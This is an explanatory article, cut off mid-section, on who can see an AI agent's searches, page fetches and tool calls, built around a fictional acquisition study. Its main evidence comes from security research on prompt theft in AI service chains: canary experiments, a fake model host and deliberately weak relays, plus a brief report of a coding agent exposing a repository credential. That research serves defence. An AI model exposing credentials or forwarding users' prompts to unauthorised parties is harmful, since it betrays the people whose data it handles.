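# Who can see an AI agent's searches and tool calls

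## What an agent sends out when it researches a question

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose its own searches, page visits and tool calls until it finishes a task. A language model alone has only its training and the text it is given. To look anything up, the agent has to send requests to other parties, such as a search company, the websites it reads or a specialised database. Internet providers and other networks carry those requests, and the company whose computers run the model receives a running record of the whole task. An observer is anyone other than the user who receives or can read part of this traffic.

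An agent leaves many more traces in a short time than a person searching by hand. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents visit between 70 and 140 domains for a single question. The user watches few of these steps, if any. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that a company using a plain chatbot could guard its data at one place, the final answer, whereas an agent can give away sensitive information long before it answers, through its queries, what it passes to tools and its intermediate results.

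### The agent loop

In this fictional example, a battery maker is considering whether to buy Norsal, a supplier of sodium-ion cells, which store energy with sodium instead of lithium. An analyst at the battery maker types: "We could pay up to €300 million for Norsal. Look into its technology, its finances and who owns it."

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A research agent works in the same way:

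1. The agent's software joins the analyst's request to some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. It sends all of this text, the prompt, to the model.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request made of a tool's name and its arguments.
3. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

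The model does not access the web itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that it only produces a request, which other software runs. In Bolin's example, the tool is named "shell" and the argument is a command that prints a file. A research agent makes the same kind of request, with a search query or a page address as the argument.

The agent platform is the company whose software runs this loop, and the model host is the company whose computers run the model. They are often the same company.

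Step 4 has a consequence that is easy to miss. In Codex, every request to the model contains the entire conversation so far. If the first prompt has length *p*, and each call together with its result adds length *s*, then after *n* calls made one at a time the software has sent

(*n* + 1)*p* + *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, as Bolin acknowledges. For the six calls in the Norsal study the sum is 7*p* + 21*s*. The sentence about €300 million travels to the model host seven times, and the first search query six times. OpenAI could avoid the repetition by storing the conversation between requests. Codex resends everything partly so that it can serve customers who have asked OpenAI to store nothing. A single turn can run to hundreds of calls, and when the prompt grows too long the software replaces it with a shorter substitute.

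### The six messages

Search companies receive much less than the model host does, because the model rewrites the user's request before it searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all search queries had fewer than 10 to 15, which is still long compared with the two to four terms people typically type into a search engine. When a prompt led to a search, the median number of queries ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and some prompts produced well over ten.

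So the price ceiling will probably stay out of the analyst's searches, and the name Norsal will almost certainly be in them. But shortening doesn't guarantee that sensitive details stay out. Amani and colleagues also found that the models add terms to their queries from earlier in the conversation and from earlier search results. If the analyst had mentioned a rival bidder an hour earlier, the bidder's name could turn up in a query about something else.

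How often an agent searches also depends on the model. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models released in early and mid-2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. So two people who ask the same question through different models can expose very different amounts to outsiders without choosing to.

In the Norsal study the agent makes three searches, visits two pages and calls one tool, a company registry. A tool server, meaning a program that receives and carries out tool calls, answers the last request. Many such servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The messages look like this:

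| Message | Content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| First search | "Norsal sodium-ion cell production capacity" | Search vendor's domain, 10:02:05, small reply |
| Second search | "Norsal debt main shareholders" | Search vendor's domain, 10:02:31, small reply |
| Third search | "Norsal Prussian white cathode patents" | Search vendor's domain, 10:03:04, small reply |
| Visit to the supplier's investor page | The rest of the address after the domain: /investors/annual-report-2025 | norsal.example, 10:03:20, large reply |
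| Visit to the patent office | The rest of the address, which includes the search "applicant=Norsal" | Patent office's domain, 10:03:52, medium reply |
| Call to the registry tool | Tool name "get_company_record"; arguments "Norsal" and "directors, owners, loans" | Tool server's domain, 10:04:30, small reply |

Content means the words of a request, whether a query, an argument or a full web address. Metadata means the other facts about the request, such as the domain, the time, the size and the sender's network address, which accompanies all six messages. The domain is part of the full web address, but it counts as metadata because it usually remains readable when the rest of the address does not.

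The third search includes the term "Prussian white," a material for the positive electrode of sodium-ion cells. The agent found the term in a result of the first search. The analyst had never mentioned it.

This example is small compared with the research that Jeong and colleagues recorded agents doing, and a real study would probably involve dozens more sites.

### What encryption hides

Nearly all of this traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts a message between the machine that sends it and the server that receives it. According to Jeong and colleagues, a party that only carries the message, such as an internet provider, the operator of an office firewall or a VPN company, cannot read full web addresses, search strings, the text of pages, the user's prompt or the agent's queries. It can still see the domains (from name lookups or the opening of each connection), their order, the timing and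 the amount of data. The receiving server can read the whole message because it has to decrypt it to answer. Anthropic states that its coding agent Claude Code encrypts all prompts and model outputs in transit, which keeps them from the networks on the way, but the model host receives them in readable form. Whoever controls the sending machine can also get around the encryption. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, did this by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that decrypted each message before passing it on.

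### Where the agent runs

The table leaves out which machine sends the messages, and the answer changes who can read what.

Suppose first that the platform fetches the pages from its own servers. With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model supplies an address and Anthropic's servers retrieve the text. The battery maker's internet provider then sees only an encrypted connection to the platform. Norsal's web server receives a visit from one of the platform's network addresses, which doesn't identify the battery maker. Similarly, when Anthropic runs the search tool, a single request from the customer can trigger several searches on Anthropic's side, and the office firewall has no separate connection to log for each of them. The website still receives the full address of the page, and Anthropic warns that publishers may keep anything in that address, even where Anthropic has promised to store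 nothing.

Now suppose the agent runs on the analyst's own computer. In McCanna's capture of Claude Code, page requests went straight from the user's machine to the website, which could log the user's network address. The internet provider can see every domain, including Norsal's and the patent office's. Norsal can see that someone at the battery maker's network address has opened its annual report. Jeong and colleagues mention interest in mergers and acquisitions among the things employees' local agents might reveal.

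Companies often run agents locally to keep information confidential, but "local" can mean two things. If the model runs on the company's own hardware, the prompt containing the €300 million figure doesn't have to leave the company. Claude Code is local in a weaker sense, because the loop runs on the user's machine but the model runs elsewhere. In that setup, the internet provider can see the domains and the model host can see the full conversation.

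One product can mix these arrangements. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes a version of the Claude desktop app for companies that get the model through another provider, such as Google Cloud or Microsoft. As of October 2026, that provider can run the searches on its own servers, while the user's device fetches the pages. A company may instead connect the app to a search vendor of its choice, such as Brave, Tavily or Exa. The model provider still receives every query, because the model writes it. In the app's coding sessions, the device also sends the domain to Anthropic before each fetch to check it against a blocklist, unless an administrator turns the check off.

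A website may receive no request at all if the page comes from a cache, which is a stored copy. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that looks in Google's own index first and contacts the live site only if the page is missing there, so whether Norsal's server records a visit depends on whether Google already holds a copy. OpenAI's search tool uses the live web by default, according to OpenAI's *Web search* as of November 2026, but developers can restrict it to cached and indexed pages. Amazon offers a similar setting, and AWS's *Web search* states that request data stays within Amazon's cloud when outside access is switched off.

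OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing from the cache, incomplete or out of date, and that results may not show when OpenAI stored them. An old annual report might well be in the cache, but a results page that the patent office generates for each search is less likely to be there. An analyst who needs last week's filings will want the live site. Using a cache keeps the request from the website and perhaps from an outside search vendor, but the company that keeps the cache still handles it.

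### Four questions for every observer

Norsal's web server receives one of the six messages. The search vendor receives three, with their full wording, and a local agent's internet provider carries all six but can read only the metadata. How useful this information is to an observer also depends on whether it can link the requests, whether it can attribute them, and what it may keep or use.

Linking means recognising that several requests belong to the same task or the same user. A search about Norsal's debt is unremarkable, since any investor might make it. The same search within a minute of two others, on Norsal's production capacity and its patents, looks more like a purchase study. Agents' requests are fairly easy to link. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning and Martins (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests from outside agents to an open search service, and grouped them into 3.97 million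 sessions. Among sessions with more than one step, over 90% had ten steps or fewer, and 89% of the gaps between steps lasted less than a minute, though the short gaps may partly reflect how Ning and Martins grouped the requests. Wording can also link requests. On average, 54% of the new terms in a query had already appeared in material that the agent had retrieved earlier in the session. A vendor that had just returned a page about Prussian white, and then received a query containing those words, could connect the two even without an account number.

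Attribution means tying requests to a named person or organisation. Linking requests to each other is not enough, because a vendor may be sure that one customer made all three searches without knowing who that customer is. An account key often identifies the customer. In the Claude desktop app, a company can put the same search vendor's key on every employee's device, which ties the searches to the company's account but does not single out the analyst. Tavily and Exa also support keys for individual users or teams, which narrow it down further. A website usually has only the visitor's network address, which identifies the battery maker if the company has registered that address in its own name. The content of a request is sometimes enough to identify the company, as when a query includes the buyer's name next to the target's.

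Contracts and law determine what an observer may keep or use. Under European Union data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. A company can be a controller for one part of a task and a processor for another, so its general privacy terms may not cover everything it receives. Microsoft's *Web search* states that the company's Data Protection Addendum, its standard contract for handling customers' data, does not apply to what the tool sends to Bing. Separate Bing terms and Microsoft's privacy statement govern that data. The controller and processor roles apply only to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The analyst's account details and the names of Norsal's directors qualify. The €300 million ceiling is in itself a business secret rather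 than personal data, so the battery maker has to protect it mainly through its contracts and trade-secret law.

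## The agent platform, the model host and the companies between them

In the Norsal study, the supplier's web server records one visit to an annual report. The model host receives the analyst's sentence about €300 million, the standing instructions, the three search queries, the text of both pages and the registry's answer, which together show the reason for the visit. It can usually link all of this to a customer account.

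The security firm Security Arsenal describes a case in which a researcher put a server on the open internet that imitated a model host. Other people's scanners found it, and directories of "free" models for developers soon listed it under the names of sought-after models. Then a real coding agent connected. Its request contained the conversation so far, a listing of the developer's files, the paths of the folders it was working in and a full inventory of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. In the Norsal study, the host would learn from such an inventory that the battery maker's agent can use a company registry, even if the agent never called it.

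Encryption doesn't hide prompts from the model host, because the host's processors must hold a prompt in decrypted form while they compute the answer. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it, but the software vendor Axoflow says it is far too slow for a leading model. On an ordinary service, customers therefore have to trust a host's promise that nobody looks at their prompts.

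### Who handles the conversation

When the analyst uses ChatGPT, the platform and the host are the same company. If the analyst instead uses a research product from a small firm that pays Anthropic for access to its model, both companies can read the conversation. The small firm also has the analyst's name and email address. Anthropic may see only that the request came from the small firm's account, unless something in the text identifies the customer, such as standing instructions that mention the battery maker. If the firm uses a router, which forwards each request to one of several hosts, at least one more company can read the conversation.

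All of these companies have suppliers of their own. The April 30, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* names twelve outside companies that handle data from business customers and from users of its API, through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. Cloudflare delivers the traffic, Microsoft provides cloud computing, Snowflake runs a data warehouse and Okta checks logins. TaskUs, in the Philippines, answers support requests and moderates content. OpenAI states that it shares samples with moderation suppliers only when its models flag the content as breaking its rules, and that the supplier's platform keeps the samples only during the review.

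Some suppliers know who the customer is without seeing the conversation. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure traffic on the website for its API customers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel and exported a dataset about some of these customers. According to *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025), the data could include account names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and the ID numbers of users and organisations. It included no prompts, API requests or keys. A thief with this dataset could learn that the battery maker was an OpenAI customer, and perhaps who managed the account, but nothing about Norsal. The ID numbers are of little use except to someone who also has a stolen log of prompts labelled with the same numbers. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

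### Training, human review and abuse monitoring

OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and grade the replies, according to a 404 Media investigation recounted in The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. The contractors see whole conversations but not the users' names. OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, a model meant to remove personal data, but the company concedes that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references to private matters.

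A filter for personal data may also miss business secrets. "We could pay up to €300 million for Norsal" contains no person's name, so if the analyst had typed it into ChatGPT, a contractor might see it word for word, even with the analyst's name removed.

Anthropic told 404 Media that it too has people review conversations to improve its models, but only those of users who have switched on the setting "Help improve our AI models". It removes account identifiers, including email addresses, before the review.

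Business terms are stricter. OpenAI states in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) that it does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. This protects the battery maker only if the analyst uses its enterprise account. An employee who pastes the same question into a personal ChatGPT account sends it under consumer terms.

Hosts also keep conversations to look for misuse, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on this have diverged. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of storage. Anthropic does this because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many requests, each of which may look innocent. It expected the rule to be unpopular and thought it might lose business.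 OpenAI agrees that attackers work this way, and its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, while the text stays on computers the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, when the software flags text, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but its staff don't see the text. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations.

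The practical difference for the battery maker is that, under Anthropic's rule, a copy of the Norsal conversation stays on the host's systems for a month, where a thief could find it. OpenAI's scheme avoids that, but software still has to read the conversations, and the customer has to trust OpenAI's account of what the software reports back.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a promise not to store requests and answers after serving them. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers but not on its consumer plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps any image that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews it manually, because the law requires it to report such material.

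Zero data retention (ZDR) restricts storage but not processing. The host still reads the full prompt to answer it, and OpenAI's automated safety checks still examine each exchange. Some suppliers also remain involved. OpenAI's April 2025 supplier list excludes Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder for API customers with ZDR but makes no such exception for Cloudflare or Microsoft.

The host's promise also covers only the host, not the search vendor, the two websites or the tool server in the Norsal study. A customer who also wants the searches deleted needs a separate promise from the search vendor. In October 2026, Cloudflare launched a service that passes agents' searches to a choice of three vendors, Ceramic.ai, Exa and Linkup, and it states that all three support ZDR for requests made through Cloudflare. The websites and the tool server would still not be covered. A court can also order a host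 to keep data it would otherwise delete, although the order cannot recover text that the host never stored.

### Routers and resellers

A router lets a developer use hundreds of models through one account and one key. OpenRouter is a large one. A router has to decrypt each request, choose a host and send the request on over a new encrypted connection. Requests may pass through several routers in a row. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that each router can read the prompts, the keys and the contents of tool calls in plain text. A compromised router can also alter the tool calls.

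Routers have their own retention rules, which may be looser than the host's. Ramp, a financial software company, runs a router called Router, which records inputs, outputs and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year, according to *Router*, its entry in Slack's app directory. A customer can switch recording off, but this does not delete what Router has already stored. If the analyst's agent used Router on its default settings, the Norsal conversation would stay there for a year even if the model host deleted it immediately.

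Some of these go-betweens are careless or criminal. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers set up deliberately weak relays on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. Strangers made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to use the relays, which became part of active routes between real users and models. About 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, passed through them. The traffic included 99 leaked credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The agent was running autonomously in 401 of those sessions. The developers probably didn't know that their work was passing through a research team's relay.

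Others knowingly sign up with an intermediary to save money. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) covers an investigation by the identity company Okta into a service that sold access to Anthropic's models for 5 to 15% of the official price. The service pooled accounts that had received free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud gives new users of its model service. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. Customers pointed their coding agent at Poison Claude's address instead of Anthropic's, and Poison Claude forwarded the prompts. Some people use such services for a degree of anonymity, and Anthropic does see only the pooled account, but the operator sees all the prompts and could leak or sell them.

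According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter customers can restrict a request to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR). An endpoint is a host's access point for a particular model. Another setting excludes hosts that may store data, but the default allows them. Opting out of training still allows hosts that keep prompts without training on them. All these settings filter hosts by their policies, so they protect data only if the hosts follow those policies.

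### The Dragos experiment

From July to November 2026, Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. HD Moore, its chief research officer and the creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, led the work. The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services and planted canaries in each one. A canary is a unique fake link or credential with no legitimate use, so any use of it shows that a person or program has handled the text around it. Dragos's canaries included web addresses and working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The accounts recorded every attempt to use the keys.

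According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider, so when a key turned up with an attacker, Dragos could look up the model and route it had been sent through. The team also tried to map the routes, using error messages that had passed through several systems and the requests that servers made to fetch images. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify.

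Dragos published the results on November 19. The most serious finding was that at least three hosts showed signs that attackers had copied customers' requests, with the earliest signs dating from mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the largest breach. During a few short windows in late October, attackers took every request Dragos sent to one host, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users, which would have let them return later. They also tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense. In total, the keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On November 1, the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven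 tool for finding ways into computer systems.

The hosts were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

At the other two breached hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR mark. The hosts may still have kept their promise to delete these requests. Moore noticed that a host had rejected some stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers copied requests as they arrived at the host. Deleting a prompt after answering it would not prevent this.

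Dragos also found leaks that required no break-in. On an AI computing marketplace that Dragos does not name, a request goes to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on ordinary logging can read and keep the prompts. Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets. According to anoni.net, the people Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections who tried to log in to its test servers one attempt at a time.

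Some hosts also seemed to ignore customers' privacy settings. Computers belonging to a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the marks gave no visible protection. The lab's computers also opened links in requests sent through some US hosts that resold its models. A customer who had picked an American host to keep data out of China would have had no reason to suspect this. Dragos told Cybernews that one of the links eventually appeared in a company's internal chat in China (*AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*).

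A visit to a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a login with a stolen key. Security software often opens links automatically to check them, and anoni.net notes that large US providers also fetched links from Dragos's prompts. MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, stored them in security logs and opened some. It said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has deleted the addresses and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

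If that account is right, MiniMax was not using its scanner to spy on customers, but the scanner still stored part of their prompts. That part can be revealing in an agent's conversation. The Norsal conversation, for example, contains the web address of a patent search for "applicant=Norsal".

Timing helps show whether a link was stored. A program that opens a link within seconds may never have saved it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a case in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after Dragos sent it, and several other devices opened it afterwards. Somebody must have stored at least the link in the meantime.

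The experiment says little in favour of the hosts where nobody touched a canary. Suppose that thieves copy a share *c* of a host's requests at random and try a share *q* of the keys they find. If Dragos sends that host *n* prompts with one key each, the chance that at least one key gets used is

1 − (1 − *cq*)^*n*

In a hypothetical case where the thieves copy one request in 1,000 and try one key in ten, Dragos would have about a 63% chance of catching them if it sent 10,000 prompts. Real thieves may be harder to catch, because they don't copy at random. The attackers in the largest breach took everything for short periods, and Dragos would miss such a theft if it wasn't testing the host at the time. If a host's staff read prompts but never try a key or open a link, *q* is zero, and Dragos can't detect the reading however many prompts it sends.

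This matters for the battery maker because a thief who reads that the company would pay up to €300 million can pass the figure to Norsal or to a rival bidder without logging in anywhere. Dragos's method detects that theft only if the same thief also takes the bait.

The results also don't measure the rate at which AI services leak, because the thefts clustered at a few hosts and one breach accounts for about two hundred keys.

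### Which hosts OpenRouter removed

OpenRouter responded on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It said it had removed three hosts, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. Dragos had flagged some of the hosts behind those endpoints, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. The company stressed that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking network routes for hosts that pass requests to third parties.

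Press accounts disagree about which three hosts OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. So does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which credits the technology site BleepingComputer. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, and according to anoni.net, OpenRouter still had not named them by December 1.

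OpenRouter's announcement supports the more cautious version. In it, OpenRouter links to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together but does not say that these are the hosts it removed. It adds that some affected hosts have published nothing. Reporters may have merged the two lists because each has three hosts, so it is still unclear which three OpenRouter removed.

The notices are useful anyway, because they show three different ways of losing a prompt. ENTER.CO summarises them:

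- At Together, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July, sent to the models MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter to a DeepSeek model. This happened on October 21 and 22 and may have continued until November 8.
- Novita had a routing error. From May 28 to November 11 it sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service.

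Storing nothing would have protected customers against the theft at Together, where the outsider downloaded old samples. It would have protected them much less at Phala, where the attacker controlled a server that was processing live requests. At Novita, customers' prompts went to a company they had not chosen. Novita says nobody broke in, so Together, Phala and Novita are probably not the three breached hosts that Dragos found.

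A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completed security tests. It has told customers who used certain MiniMax models on its platform to treat any password or key in their prompts as exposed. Customers can replace a password, but not information such as the battery maker's price ceiling.

### Running the model oneself

Moore recommends that organisations run models on their own hardware where they can, and otherwise buy directly from a major provider. Buying directly removes the router and the resellers, but the host still has the whole conversation. Running both the model and the agent's software in-house also removes the host and the platform, so no outside company needs to hold the whole conversation.

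Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp run open models on a company's own computers. Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends prompts to outside servers, so installing it does not guarantee that prompts stay on the company's computers. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for running models locally is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running models locally is worth the effort only for the most sensitive work.

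The company also becomes responsible for protecting the server. According to Zenity Labs, self-hosted model servers run on predictable ports, often lack a login and return information about themselves to anyone who sends a request, so an outsider can gather details about one without exploiting any flaw. Companies that combine their own models with rented ones often route requests through a gateway that they run themselves. Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a gateway that ran LiteLLM, a common gateway program, and concluded that the attackers had probably got in through its internet-facing part. Such a gateway may hold the keys to every model provider the company uses, along with database logins and routing settings.

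Even if the battery maker runs the model itself, the six messages still go to the search vendor, the websites and the tool server. If a platform previously fetched the pages, moving the agent in-house also reveals the battery maker's own network address to Norsal and the patent office, unless the company routes the traffic through a third party.

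## Search and retrieval vendors

A search vendor answers an agent's queries with links, extracts or the full text of pages. Google, Microsoft and Brave run their own indexes of the web, while some other vendors pass queries on to another company's search engine. Either way, the vendor normally reads the words of a query to answer it. In the Norsal study, the vendor receives the three searches about production capacity, debt and patents, but probably not the price ceiling.

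A vendor that also fetches pages learns which results the agent chose to open. Tavily, for instance, has one tool for searching and another for extracting a page's text. If the agent used both, Tavily would know that the agent fetched Norsal's annual report after its search about Norsal's debt.

### Whose account the query comes from

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the search vendor usually receives the query under the platform's account, mixed with many other users' queries. OpenAI lists Bing as one of its outside search providers on its help page for ChatGPT search. It says there that it separates queries from the user's identity before sharing them, but may pass on a general location based on the user's IP address. Anthropic added Brave Search to its public list of subprocessors in March 2025, as the software developer Simon Willison noticed at the time.

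According to Brave's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on November 3, Brave knows which customer's account made a request but cannot tell which of that customer's users was behind it. This protects the analyst if the customer is a platform with millions of users, but much less if the customer is the battery maker. It offers no protection if the analyst opened the account personally to run an agent at home, because Brave holds the account holder's name and email address and the analyst is the only user.

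A network address can also identify the user. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) allow Microsoft to collect the end user's network address along with the request, its time and the results. (Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answer on.) When the platform's servers send the query, Microsoft receives the user's address only if the platform passes it on.

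A vendor could also link queries by their wording. Few people search for Norsal because it is a small company, so three queries with its name within a minute stand out even in a platform's pooled traffic. But the vendor could not tell who was behind them unless a query also named the battery maker.

Some vendors accept searches without an account. Tavily calls this keyless access, and *What Keyless Search Really Means for Your Data*, by Tavily employee Bar-On, recommends it only for trying the product out. A user without a contract has little say over what happens to the query. Brave accepts payment for each request in a digital currency, and the signed payment replaces the account key. The payment is recorded permanently on a public blockchain, where outsiders can see which wallet paid Brave and when, but not the query. Anyone who knows that the wallet belongs to a battery maker, for example,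 could notice a burst of research just before a bid.

Users don't always know which vendor handles their agent's searches. Bar-On describes developers who ran a popular open-source agent on their own machines and discovered, mostly from their network logs, that its searches went to a vendor they had never chosen. The engineer who had set that default worked for the vendor and had not disclosed the affiliation. The project reversed the change. Default vendors are common and can be disclosed openly. For example, Nous Research's *Web Search & Extract* lists Firecrawl as the default for its Hermes Agent, next to the alternatives.

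### Microsoft's terms for Bing

Microsoft's grounding terms of November 2025 do not count a search query as "Customer Data", unlike a document that the same customer stores in Microsoft's cloud, and they exclude the query from the Data Protection Addendum. Microsoft and the customer are independent controllers, so Microsoft decides how to use any personal data in the query, within its privacy statement and the law. The terms set no storage period. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, as of July 2026, add that data sent to Bing from Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, leaves the customer's compliance and geographic boundary. These three queries would therefore leave Europe even if the European battery maker had paid to keep its data there.

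Customers of Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, have had better terms since early February 2026. Microsoft announced them on January 30 in *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data*. In the September 2026 version of the product terms, Microsoft promises not to use the queries to improve Bing, build advertising profiles, track users or train foundation models. It also promises to share them only with contracted suppliers bound by equivalent terms and to treat them as the customer's confidential information. The Data Protection Addendum still does not apply.

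These promises apply only when people sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. They would cover an agent that the battery maker built for its own signed-in staff, but not a chatbot on its public website that visitors can use without logging in.

As of May 2026, Microsoft's help page on web search in Copilot Studio still stated that Bing logs the queries and uses them to improve its ranking and results. For signed-in users, that contradicts the contract. The page may be out of date, and the contract is the document a customer can enforce, but an administrator who read only the help page would be misinformed.

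The same page states that the queries carry no customer ID, cookie or tracking token, and concludes that Bing can't attribute any query to an organisation. That conclusion is too strong, because the text of a query can still contain a company's name.

SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that in June Microsoft added a clause limiting its liability for breaking the Copilot Studio promises to the same extent as for a breach of its Customer Data commitments. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, interprets the clause as giving customers a concrete basis for enforcement. The clause is useful, but it sets a ceiling on damages and doesn't bring back the Data Protection Addendum. A customer would still have to discover that Microsoft had misused a query and prove the resulting loss.

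Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has similar commitments, and Microsoft removes user and customer identifiers before those queries reach Bing.

Web IQ, a newer Microsoft search service for agents, takes the opposite approach to linking. PPC Land's *Microsoft Web IQ* (2026) dates its launch to June 2, and as of November the service was open only to selected enterprise customers. Its October 2026 terms again make Microsoft an independent controller and exclude the Data Protection Addendum. For each session, the customer's application must also send Microsoft a session ID and report which search results it used and which of those the user then acted on. The report is due within 15 minutes of each response. Customers have up to 60 days from the start of the contract to begin reporting, and failing to report is a material breach unless Microsoft has granted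 a waiver.

A session is a period of activity by one user, and might end after half an hour of inactivity. If the battery maker's agent used Web IQ, the application would tell Microsoft which results it had used from each of the three Norsal searches, and that the analyst had clicked through to the annual report, for example. These reports would share a session ID, so Microsoft could link the searches without guessing from their timing. The session ID doesn't name anyone, but the account key already identifies the battery maker.

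### Google's storage periods

Google Cloud's rules vary by type of grounding. As of July 2026, Google may store logs from Grounding with Google Search for up to three days and use them to debug the system. The logs hold queries derived from the user's prompt and any context the customer supplies, and the terms describe this material as not associated with any customer or end user. The wording is ambiguous and could also be read as permission to log the context itself. On either reading, Google may log the words "Norsal debt main shareholders" for up to three days without the battery maker's name attached.

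Google omits this clause for Web Grounding for Enterprise, which searches a Google Cloud index instead of Google's ordinary search engine. Google's general promise for generative AI services still applies: without the customer's permission, it won't store prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needs to produce the answer. This is the better choice for the Norsal study if the Google Cloud index contains the pages the agent needs.

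Grounding with Google Maps has the longest retention period. Google stores the prompt, the context and the generated answer for 30 days, and may use them for debugging and testing. The Maps clause does not include the wording about separating the material from the customer. It covers the prompt itself, while the search clause covers queries derived from the prompt. If the analyst wrote "Plan a visit to Norsal's factory before we make our offer", Google could keep that sentence for 30 days.

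The limits on how Google stores and uses search-grounding data are recent. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (April 9, 2024) allowed the company to store and use the user's prompt, the context and the results under its general privacy policy. The terms set no storage period and did not limit the purpose to debugging. They applied while search grounding was still a preview product, which customers were not allowed to use commercially without Google's written permission.

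A developer can also reach Google's models through the Gemini API, outside the cloud contract. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, as of April 2025, allow Google to collect additional data when the developer turns on search grounding. The data terms for the same model and search engine can therefore depend on which Google product the developer signed up for.

### Brave, Exa and Tavily

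Smaller vendors sell search to developers directly, and their terms differ most on whether they may use queries to improve their own products.

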